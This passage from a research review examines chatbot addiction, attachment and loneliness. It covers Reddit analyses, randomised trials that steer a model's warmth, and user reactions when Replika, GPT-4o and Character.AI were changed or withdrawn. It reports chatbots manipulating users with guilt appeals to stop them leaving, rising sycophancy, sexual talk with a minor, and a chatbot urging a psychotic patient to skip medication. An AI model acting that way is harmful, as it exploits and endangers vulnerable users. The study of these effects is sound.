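Online posts let users describe their troubles in their own way, including problems that researchers did not think to put in a questionnaire. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments, drawn from 14 communities, in which people said they were addicted to a chatbot.

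Of the 334 entries, 197 described symptoms. Among these, 55.3% mentioned salience, 32.0% conflict with other parts of life, 22.8% relapse, 19.3% withdrawal and 14.2% mood modification, while 23.9% described trouble managing emotions. Two people dreamed that they had relapsed. The percentages apply only to entries with symptoms, so the 38 people who described withdrawal were 11% of the full set.

Shen and colleagues found that users tended to open more conversations or turn to the chatbot for more purposes, but did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time. Griffiths's rule requires all six components, so it is doubtful that these posts describe addiction. But people write posts to share what is troubling them, not to report every symptom, so they may have had symptoms they didn't mention.

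The posts about conflict offer some evidence of impairment, which critics say is lacking. One user described spending the entire day on role-play and neglecting schoolwork. But nobody checked such accounts or established how long the problems had lasted.

The researchers sorted most of the entries into three types. In escapist role-play, users become absorbed in stories and characters they create with the chatbot. In the pseudosocial companion type, they treat the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. In the epistemic rabbit hole, they ask one question after another, often telling themselves they are being productive.

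| | Escapist role-play | Pseudosocial companion | Epistemic rabbit hole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entries | 125 | 86 | 13 |
| Risk factor in the posts | Excessive daydreaming | Loneliness | None identified |
| Chatbot features | Customisation, several chats at once | Agreement, emotional manipulation | Instant answers |
| Salience* | 66% | 47% | 4 of 9 |
| Trouble managing emotions* | 17% | 36% | 2 of 9 |

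*Among entries that described symptoms.

Role-play was the most common type, although most earlier research on chatbot addiction had focused on companionship. Many role-players already daydreamed so much that it interfered with their lives, and the chatbot made the daydreams more vivid. One wrote, in the researchers' paraphrase, "Eventually I found no real interest in anything beyond using the bots." Some used the chatbot to talk to a celebrity or television character they already loved, so parasocial research applies quite directly to them. None of the other frameworks identifies daydreamers as a risk group.

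The companion type is closer to what attachment theory predicts, since its users were often lonely and went to the chatbot for comfort. When people tried to delete their accounts, Character.AI warned them that they would lose "the love that we shared", which resembles the guilt appeals that De Freitas describes. But three users liked the chatbot because it could not be hurt, and someone who values a chatbot for needing no care is unlikely to feel guilty about leaving it.

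Little is certain about the rabbit-hole type because it has so few cases. Shen and colleagues suggest that very curious people may be at risk, but this is a guess based on other research. Several of these users complained of brain fog or other changes in their thinking. The type refers to a compulsion to keep asking questions, not to the delusional spirals in the chat logs.

### What users say helped them stop

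In 79 of the Reddit entries, users said whether a particular remedy had worked. The most common remedy was cutting down or quitting, often by deleting the app. Thirteen people found this helpful and 15 did not, and results were mixed for all three types. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and still could not stop.

Role-players did better when they replaced the chatbot with something similar, such as writing stories, drawing, gaming or role-playing with other people. They also benefited from ordinary hobbies. Role-players called these two approaches helpful in 18 of the 19 entries about them. One user advised choosing a hobby that matched the character. For example, someone who role-played with chefs could try new recipes.

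Spending more time with other people helped all four companion users who mentioned it and none of the three role-players who did. This makes sense if companion users go to a chatbot for company and role-players go for the story. If the type of use made no difference, chance would divide four successes and three failures this way once in 35 times. But the researchers compared several remedies across three types of use, so one striking difference could easily have arisen by chance.

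These reports are useful for deciding what to test, but they are not evidence that the remedies work. People who took up drawing and liked it may be more likely to post about it than people who tried it and went back to the chatbot. Some people would also have cut down without any remedy. Because the researchers searched for posts about addiction, they found people who already saw their use that way and missed contented users, as well as grieving users who never thought of the bond as an addiction. The posts therefore cannot be used to estimate how common any of the three types is.

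### Whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first

Most of these surveys collected answers from each person only once, so they cannot show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Researchers can learn more by surveying the same people repeatedly and checking which changes first.

*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they felt later.

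Both results could be right. Feeling cut off may lead people to chatbots, as attachment theory and the compensation view of parasocial bonds predict, and using chatbots may then leave some of them feeling more isolated. The broader measure was also more stable, so a year may have been too short for chatbot use to change it noticeably. But a bad week can easily affect the answer to a single question, so the first result is less certain.

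The study concerns loneliness, so it does not show whether attachment anxiety comes before compulsive use. Repeated surveys also cannot rule out a third cause. For example, a divorce might lead someone to start using a companion chatbot in March and make them lonelier by June, even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

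## Randomised trials

A randomised trial can largely rule out other causes, such as a recent divorce, because random assignment puts roughly equal numbers of recently divorced people in each group. If the groups are large and fare differently, the most likely reason is the chatbot each group used.

### How researchers adjust a chatbot's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested relationship-seeking behaviour directly. They made versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that differed in how much the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences, disclosed things about "itself" and showed interest in the user.

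A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations while the model is running:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with activations (2, 5) and vector (1, −2). Setting λ to 0.5 would give (2.5, 4), and setting it to −1 would give (1, 7). At λ = 0 the model behaves as usual.

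To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues used almost 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking reply and one relationship-avoiding reply. They trained the vector so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that as λ rose, the chatbot seemed steadily warmer and remained coherent.

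The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be friendly or formal, because users can override a chatbot's instructions through conversation. When simulated users made requests such as "talk to me like we're close friends", models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

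However, steering also changed the model's sycophancy, which rose on standard tests from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials only used values from −1 to 1, but the warmer chatbots presumably still agreed with people more than the colder ones did. The trials therefore can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement.

### Four weeks with a warmer or colder chatbot

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who matched the population in age, gender and race. They talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a type of topic (their own emotional and personal concerns, or UK policy debates), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey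 about a month later. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so comparisons between the trials are weaker evidence than comparisons within either.

The table shows how much higher people scored on average with relationship-seeking chatbots (λ above 0) than with relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0). All the scales ran from 0 to 100, and every difference except the one for helpfulness was statistically significant.

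| Outcome in the four-week trial | Difference in points |
| --- | --- |
| Found the chatbot engaging | 7.4 |
| Found it helpful | 0.2 |
| Was sad that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Felt connected and understood | 10.3 |
| Relied on it | 2.7 |
| Felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Saw it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
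| Thought that AI seems conscious | 11.0 |
| Thought that AI is conscious | 4.9 |

This is the best causal evidence so far that a chatbot's manner leads people to bond with it, as attachment theory and parasocial research predict. But the comparison group used deliberately cold chatbots, so part of each difference may come from people being put off by the coldness.

In the first session, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm chatbots, and the rest from people growing to like the cold ones. Developers who train a chatbot on ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy its warmth a month later.

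Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about two points a week on average, and faster with warmer chatbots. The researchers measured it by asking people how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. In earlier weeks they knew they would talk to it again on Monday, so the late rise may reflect the approaching end more than a bond that had been growing all month. The approaching end doesn't explain why people with warm chatbots were sadder, since everyone's access ended after four weeks.

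At the end, people could also show attachment by spending unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot instead of leaving at once, and 44% did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session. However, people with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones, partly because many people said goodbye to even the coldest version. Some may have done so out of politeness or curiosity rather than attachment.

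Appeal, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at moderate warmth (around λ = 0.5) and were lower at λ = 1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are put off by a chatbot that expresses too much emotion or claims to have lived a human life. They also had another model score the replies of 100 language models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about the same as their chatbot at λ = 0.3, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the peak.

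Memory made little difference, although people clearly noticed it. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend but had no significant effect on how engaging people found the chatbot. Even without memory, people thought the warm chatbots were more personalised than the cold ones, so warmth may create an illusion of being known. The memory consisted of summaries of short daily chats, and a companion that recalls two years of someone's life might have a greater effect.

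The topic of conversation had a larger effect than memory. People who discussed their feelings relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those who debated policy, which is about three times the effect of warmth on reliance. The gap grew over the month.

Attachment theory implies that dependable kindness should do people some good, but four weeks of talking to a warm chatbot did not measurably improve psychosocial health. On a combined measure of wellbeing, depression and anxiety, the average difference between warm and cold chatbots was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. There was no significant difference in loneliness and social connection either. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm chatbot, but this boost shrank over the month.

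People who talked about their feelings ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group was better off and the group that talked about feelings was about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that talking about feelings failed to provide a benefit, rather than causing direct harm, though this relies on comparing the two trials with each other, which is the weaker comparison.

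The effect on beliefs about consciousness is relevant to delusions because many of the users whose chat logs and reports researchers have studied believed their chatbot was conscious. A month with a warm chatbot made people more inclined to believe that AI in general is conscious, but a single session did not. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious, and a five-point shift in opinion is very different from a delusion.

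### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

The addiction model predicts that the urge to use a chatbot will grow more than the enjoyment of it. Kirk and colleagues tested this by tracking each person's liking (how likeable and engaging they found the chatbot) and wanting (their separation distress). They sorted people by whether each measure rose or fell over the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
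| --- | --- | --- |
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less are the group that worries the researchers, who call this pattern a sign of "dependency formation". To show how much the chatbot's behaviour contributed, they calculated the number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be affected:

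number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it)

Compared with relationship-avoiding chatbots, relationship-seeking ones led to the pattern in one extra person in every 23, or about 4 in every 100. The odds ratio that Kirk and colleagues report (1.28) implies that roughly 25% of people with a relationship-seeking chatbot showed the pattern, against 21% with a relationship-avoiding one. Among people who discussed their feelings with a relationship-seeking chatbot, one extra person in every 11 showed it, compared with those who debated policy with a relationship-avoiding one. That is about 9 extra people in every 100, or roughly 27% against 18%.

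Most of the people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would therefore probably have shown it with a cold one too. "Harm" is also a strong word for this pattern, because the main classification used only the direction of each change. Someone whose liking fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly at the end of the study could count. Wanting rose for 68% of all participants, as one would expect if the approaching end made many people sadder.

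Sadness at an ending is also a doubtful measure of wanting, since a person can be sad that a holiday is over without feeling compelled to book another. Kirk and colleagues use the same question to measure attachment, so higher scores could support either framework. People's stated interest in future AI companionship is closer to wanting, and it did rise with warm chatbots, but people can report an intention on a questionnaire without having a craving.

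Kirk and colleagues see two differences from addiction. A larger dose of a drug usually makes dependence worse, but the warmest chatbot put people off. People with severe addictions also carry on despite serious harm, whereas the participants merely gained nothing. They think "displacement" may be a better description, meaning that heavy use takes up time people could have spent on sleep, exercise or friends.

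The first difference is weaker evidence against the addiction model than it might seem, because λ measures how intense the chatbot's personality is, not how much reward it provides. People found the warmest chatbot less appealing than the moderate one, and under the addiction model a less rewarding product should not produce a stronger habit.

The second difference is more serious, but the trial could hardly have tested it. The researchers set the times of the conversations, kept them short and paid people to take part, so nobody could stay up all night with the chatbot or try to stop and fail. The trial therefore supports one part of the addiction model, the claim that liking and wanting can diverge, but it did not test loss of control.

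### Voice, topic and heavy use

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran an earlier trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal conversations (for example, reflecting on what one is grateful for), non-personal conversations (such as how historical events shaped technology) or conversations about anything the person liked. Participants reported their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

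In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that people who used voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who used text, provided they didn't use it for long. They also reported that personal conversations made people slightly lonelier but less dependent. In a revised version that October, they reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of the four outcomes.

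The original analysis compared people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, even though the assigned condition had affected that time. This may help to explain the change. People spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 minutes with the engaging voice. Someone who used text for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen compared with someone who used the engaging voice for the same time. If keen people are more prone to dependence, text will look worse than voice in such a comparison even if the two have identical effects.

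The best-known finding from this trial is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This is a correlation. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so something else that happened during the month could have affected both their use and their loneliness. An article the MIT Media Lab lists under the headline *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier* acknowledges that lonely people may be more likely to seek a bond with a chatbot.

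Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly across the whole trial. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain both changes, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot. De Freitas raises the same objection to using the trial as evidence that chatbots replace human company.

Like Kirk and colleagues, Fang and colleagues found that the chatbot's manner had no effect on loneliness. The two trials differ on attachment, since the engaging voice in Fang and colleagues' trial did not make people significantly more dependent. That voice may have been too similar to the comparison, which was ordinary ChatGPT rather than a chatbot that kept its distance. Most people also reported very little dependence, with an average score of 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after a week of use.

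In the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) observed people's ordinary use of ChatGPT. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 heavy users of voice mode for three months. According to heise online's *OpenAI study*, most people used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and a small number of users accounted for much of the emotional content. Those few were also among the heaviest users. Because the researchers did not assign people to different kinds of use, the study can show who uses ChatGPT emotionally but not how that use affects them. It does suggest that an average over all users could hide a problem in the small group that matters most here.

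### Self-disclosure and the label "AI"

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) compared how close people felt to a human and to an AI. In the study, 492 German university students answered a series of questions online and read a partner's answers to the same questions. Some had small talk, while others had "deep talk", such as describing their most treasured memory. Afterwards they chose one of nine pictures of overlapping circles to show how close they felt to the partner, with 9 the closest.

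Six students wrote the human answers in advance, and Google's PaLM 2 model wrote the AI answers while playing six fictional students. In the first experiment, all participants believed they were talking to another student in real time. After deep talk, they felt closer to the AI (4.48) than to the humans (3.85). After small talk, they felt slightly closer to the humans, but that difference could have been due to chance.

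The AI characters' answers contained more words about themselves, their emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. Self-disclosure is therefore a plausible cause of this closeness, as parasocial research would predict. But Kleinert and colleagues did not vary self-disclosure on its own. They also used only six human and six AI partners for deep talk, so the two sets of answers could have differed in other ways.

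In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that their partner was an AI. This lowered closeness by about half a point, whether a human or an AI had written the answers. The AI's advantage also disappeared in this group, where the reported averages imply scores of about 3.7 for both human and AI answers. These averages match the paper's full title, which says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". However, the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not significant (p = 0.155), so the "only" is less certain than the title suggests.

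Closeness still grew by about one point during the conversation when people knew their partner was an AI. This agrees with the prediction from parasocial research that reminding users they are talking to a machine will not end the bond.

The answers were written beforehand, so none responded to anything the participant had said. Real chatbots do reply to their users, as Banks notes, but an apparent exchange of confidences was enough to make these students feel closer to their partners, at least for 15 minutes.

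Experiments have also tested the guilt appeals that companion apps make when users try to leave. De Freitas reports that these tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population. This shows that they can keep users in a conversation longer. A longer trial is needed to test whether they deepen the bond or make people feel responsible for the chatbot, as his theory proposes.

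### Chatbots compared with people and pastimes

Neither the Kirk trials nor the MIT trial compared chatbots with other ways of spending the time. De Freitas describes several experiments that did. In his own, talking to an AI companion eased loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. People felt better after each session during a week of daily use, but the benefits did not build up from one day to the next. He attributes the relief to the chatbot making people feel heard.

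In a less favourable 2026 trial, Li, Folk and colleagues found that texting a supportive chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen person. De Freitas notes that the human pairs had briefly met face to face beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. These are reasonable objections, though a real companion chatbot can't meet its user face to face either. The result suggests that a bond with a chatbot could harm users indirectly, by taking time they might have spent with someone who would have helped more.

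### Why the trials can't settle the question of psychosis

These trials mostly studied the general population, and Kleinert and colleagues excluded anyone with mental health problems, so the trials cannot show how a warm or sycophantic chatbot affects someone prone to psychosis. Kirk and colleagues make the same point about vulnerable users in general.

Even a large trial is too small to detect a rare harm. If none of the 1,996 people who began conversations in Kirk and colleagues' main trial had become psychotic, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, by a common statistical rule that divides three by the number of people. That rate would amount to 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025.

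An average can also hide such a harm. If one person in a thousand got worse by three standard deviations, a severe decline, the group's average would fall by only 0.003 standard deviations, far too little for any of these trials to detect.

Participants also used chatbots far less than people in the worst cases did. They talked for a few minutes a day, often on topics the researchers had chosen, whereas some users in the chat logs exchanged thousands of messages in a single conversation. In the stress-vulnerability model, much of the danger comes from lost sleep, which a ten-minute daily session is unlikely to cause.

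## What happened when chatbots were changed or withdrawn

Companies have several times taken a companion chatbot away from thousands of attached users, which no ethics committee would let researchers do. Unlike the trial participants, these users had chosen their chatbot and had often used it for months or years.

The frameworks predict different reactions to the sudden loss of a chatbot. Attachment theory predicts that users will grieve for that particular partner and turn down an equally pleasant replacement. The addiction model predicts that they will crave the chatbot until withdrawal fades or they find a substitute. Parasocial research predicts a break-up milder than the end of a human relationship, and the folie à deux framework predicts that a delusion the user got from the chatbot will fade.

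| | Replika | GPT-4o, first removal | GPT-4o, retirement | Character.AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change | End of erotic role-play | GPT-5 replaced it | Removal from ChatGPT | End of open-ended chat for under-18s |
| Date | February 2023 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | By 25 November 2025 |
| Notice | None | None | 15 days | 27 days |
| What users still had | The same companion, without sex | GPT-5 | Newer models | The app's other features |

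Replika and ChatGPT users still had a chatbot to talk to after the changes, so their reactions can show whether a substitute was good enough. The Character.AI ban is less useful for this because it removed every character at once.

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play worldwide, and chatbots that used to flirt back now replied, "let's change the subject".

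*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from the month before the change with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and from a quarter of all posts to 38%. They did not rise similarly at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the season nor updates in general can easily explain the increase. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, and their share of all posts increased fivefold, but only to about one post in 150.

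The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had classified as sad. In 40 of them, the writer was sad about losing their Replika altogether, although the app still worked. But mentions of refunds rose from 3 posts to 321, so some users were annoyed at paying for a faulty product.

A survey helps to separate disappointment from mourning. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things and to rate their feelings out of 100. The users expected to be as disappointed about losing their favourite app as about losing their Replika (75 for each), but they expected to mourn their Replika (64) more than an app, a car or a favourite game character. They expected to mourn only a pet more (75). The researchers recruited these users through Replika's official online communities, so they were probably keener than most users.

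In an experiment with 320 users of companion apps, people who imagined an update that made their companion cold gave an average mourning score of 51, compared with 8 when nothing changed. Offering them the old version back reduced the score to 39. In another experiment, 302 users were asked about improvements. Mourning scores were 14 when they imagined no change, 21 when the companion understood language better, and 40 when it could love 600 other users at once. Participants agreed that both updates made the companion more capable. The greater mourning after the second update fits attachment theory better than the addiction model, although a companion that loves 600 other people may also be less rewarding to talk to.

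On 24 March 2023, Replika's owner let users who had joined before February return to the old version. It is unclear how much this helped. Reviews such as *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* repeat the finding that the negativity lasted close to a month, but the Reddit data end in February, so the month reflects the length of the study rather than the time users took to recover.

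### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these customers needed more time to move tasks such as creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

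People protested the loss of GPT-4o for practical reasons as well as out of grief. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Some people mourned a persona they had named, and one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the model to a friend and "cried all morning".

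Lai also found anger about the loss of choice. Only 31 posts used words such as "forced", but 52% of them contained demands for rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. They were no more likely to express grief. None of the five frameworks predicts this anger, which people could also feel if a popular feature were removed from a spreadsheet program.

In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) followed the hashtag through GPT-4o's retirement to the end of March 2026, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around the retirement, despite the two weeks' notice, and then gradually declined. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Only 2.3% of all the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives.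 A language model classified the posts, and Wu has so far checked only its classification of the reasons, using a sample of 200.

In September 2025, between the two removals, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model during a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. About a fifth of the posts that made a demand objected to this and similar interventions. In attachment terms, the switch replaced a trusted figure when the user was upset.

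Wu's figures look like what attachment theory predicts, which is that people refuse substitutes. But people who were content with another model had little reason to post under #keep4o, and the replacements may have been less rewarding. GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in Kirgis and colleagues' tests, and TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* reports a belief that GPT-4o's successor in 2026 was designed to set firmer boundaries. Someone addicted to praise would also object to a chatbot that praised them less.

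Many users called the new models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and found that empathy scores were indistinguishable across generations of GPT models. Users may therefore have missed a familiar personality, or something empathy scores don't measure, such as flattery.

De Freitas describes a comparison of reactions to the Replika change and the launch of GPT-5. Both caused a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often described a total loss of the companion's persona. In both groups, people who called the chatbot an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health and a longing for its return. Attachment theory predicts this, but the evidence is partly circular, because someone who writes about losing a partner will naturally use the language of loss.

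### Character.AI's end to open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would ban under-18s from talking to its chatbots. It began by limiting them to two hours a day. Parents were suing the company, in one case over a teenager's death (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

There is much less evidence about teenagers' reactions to the ban than about reactions to the other two episodes. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, quotes a teenager who "cried over it for days". *"Death" of a Chatbot* found several users who called the ban "absolute hell". In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a young user says the app had helped them manage their mental health. The same study also describes a chatbot that continued using sexual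 language after a user said they were underage, so for some teenagers the ban removed a source of harm as well as comfort.

It is hard to tell what the teenagers were mourning. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), Character.AI has more than 10 million characters, and users can talk to as many as they like. A teenager who cried for days might have missed one beloved character, the stories they were writing, or the habit itself. Role-play was the most common type of addiction in the posts Shen and colleagues studied, so the stories may have mattered more to many users than any single character.

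Before the ban took effect, a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that teenagers who detached too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide, according to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*. None of these sources includes counts of self-harm cases before and after the ban. Some teenagers also kept their access because, as *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* notes, it was easy to sign up with a false age.

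Under the age limit, users who had just turned 18 could keep chatting, while 17-year-olds could not. The two groups should otherwise be very similar, so the 18-year-olds could serve as a control group. Comparing the groups' mood, sleep and use of other chatbots would be a much better test of the effects of losing access than reading posts, provided the researchers knew everyone's real age.

### Substitutes and recovery

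Many users who looked for a substitute wanted a copy of the partner they had lost. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own versions of the model before its retirement. Banks found something similar among 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed in 2023. Lai reports that those who thought of the companion as a persona they could move tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was bound to the app grieved as if it had died. Someone who only craved conversation could have opened any other chatbot.

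*Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of users' bonds with companion chatbots and their reactions when the chatbots were changed or lost. Some users gradually regained self-control and spent more time with people, while others had lasting anxiety and unresolved grief. The review was qualitative, so it does not show which outcome was more common. The reports of withdrawal and severe distress came largely from users' online posts, not from clinical diagnoses.

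Recovery may depend partly on whether the loss seems final. *"Death" of a Chatbot* reports that users who thought a change was reversible kept trying to fix their companion, while those who chose to end the relationship showed more closure. The first group resembles the child in Bowlby's account who keeps searching for a carer who might still return. But the users who chose to leave may already have been less attached or more ready to stop.

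Users can feel loss even when they choose to leave a chatbot. One married man had role-played as a prince with a female knight who protected him. He deleted the app because he was spending more and more time in that world and constantly thinking about it. He knew she was "just lines of code", but he felt empty without her. His preoccupation fits the addiction model, and his grief for a character he knew to be unreal fits research on parasocial relationships.

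Quitting chatbots is also fairly common. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. They may have stopped for many reasons, including boredom, so this is not a recovery rate, but it suggests that many people leave without joining a public protest.

### Why posts are a poor measure of harm

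*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 30 changes and shutdowns on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. It tracked Reddit posts before and after each event, and used other Reddit communities to estimate what would have happened without the event. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief rose immediately after the changes. Suicidal expression, loneliness and grief rose more when a change removed more of the features that users relied on to maintain their relationship with the chatbot.

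The control communities help rule out background trends, but they do not consist of equally attached users who kept their chatbots. Do and colleagues also required existing evidence of a negative reaction before including most changes, so the average effect they report is likely to be worse than that of a typical update.

Another problem with counting posts is that the people who post can change. In the Replika study, posts rose from 93 to 374 a day. If upset users start posting while contented ones stay quiet, the average post will become sadder even if nobody who was already posting feels worse.

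The most vocal users are also a small minority. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's study posted about ten times each on average. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*). If that means 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, it is about 800,000 people, far more than the roughly 21,000 who signed a petition to save the model. The 0.1% also leaves out free users who would have chosen GPT-4o if they could.

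### Which predictions held

Attachment theory fit users' reactions best, since many mourned a particular chatbot partner, rejected the replacement or tried to rebuild what they had lost. Their grief shows an affectional bond, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot had served as a safe haven or a secure base.

Parasocial research correctly predicted that people would grieve for a partner they knew to be artificial. Its prediction that the break-up would be milder than losing a human partner is harder to judge, because the Replika survey included no questions about that kind of loss. Users expected to mourn their companion more than a favourite game character, so the bond may be stronger than those usually studied in parasocial research.

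The addiction model is still largely untested because none of these studies measured cravings week by week. The decline in #keep4o posts after February 2026 could mean that users' withdrawal symptoms were fading, but people also stop campaigning when they have lost. Users who switched happily to another chatbot would rarely appear in the data.

The classical account of folie à deux predicts that separation from the chatbot should help, but this is untested too. GPT-4o's retirement was a good opportunity to test it, since that model produced most of the messages in the delusional chat logs where the model is known. However, the studies of the retirement did not measure delusions, and users could continue the same conversation with a newer model. Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* that losing a chatbot may instead be especially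 dangerous for someone with a delusional attachment to it, though they offer no data. Researchers could look for patients whose notes mention GPT-4o before February 2026 and check whether their delusions faded or worsened after the retirement.

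## Treatments, design changes and laws

Clinicians, companies and lawmakers have had to act before researchers established which framework is right. Each remedy makes sense under at least one framework, but most of the evidence for these remedies is indirect. The most detailed account of treatment describes one patient who received several remedies at once.

### A patient whose chatbot told him to skip his medicine

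Palaniyappan and Krishnadas describe a 19-year-old man in a programme for people with a first episode of psychosis. A school counsellor had earlier treated him for social anxiety. He had become withdrawn and believed that online media carried coded messages guiding him on a "mission". He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. His doctors prescribed daily paliperidone, an antipsychotic, and his parents supported the treatment.

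After six weeks the young man had improved very little, and his parents noticed that he was becoming more secretive. He had spent a few hours at a time on games and social media, but now spent most evenings alone with a chatbot. A peer-support worker won his trust and learned that he called the chatbot Noah and felt that nobody else understood him. When he told it about his worries over the drug, it agreed more than once that "all chemicals are poisons" and urged him to skip doses. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas think this probably contributed to the treatment's failure, though he may also have skipped doses because he did not think he was ill.

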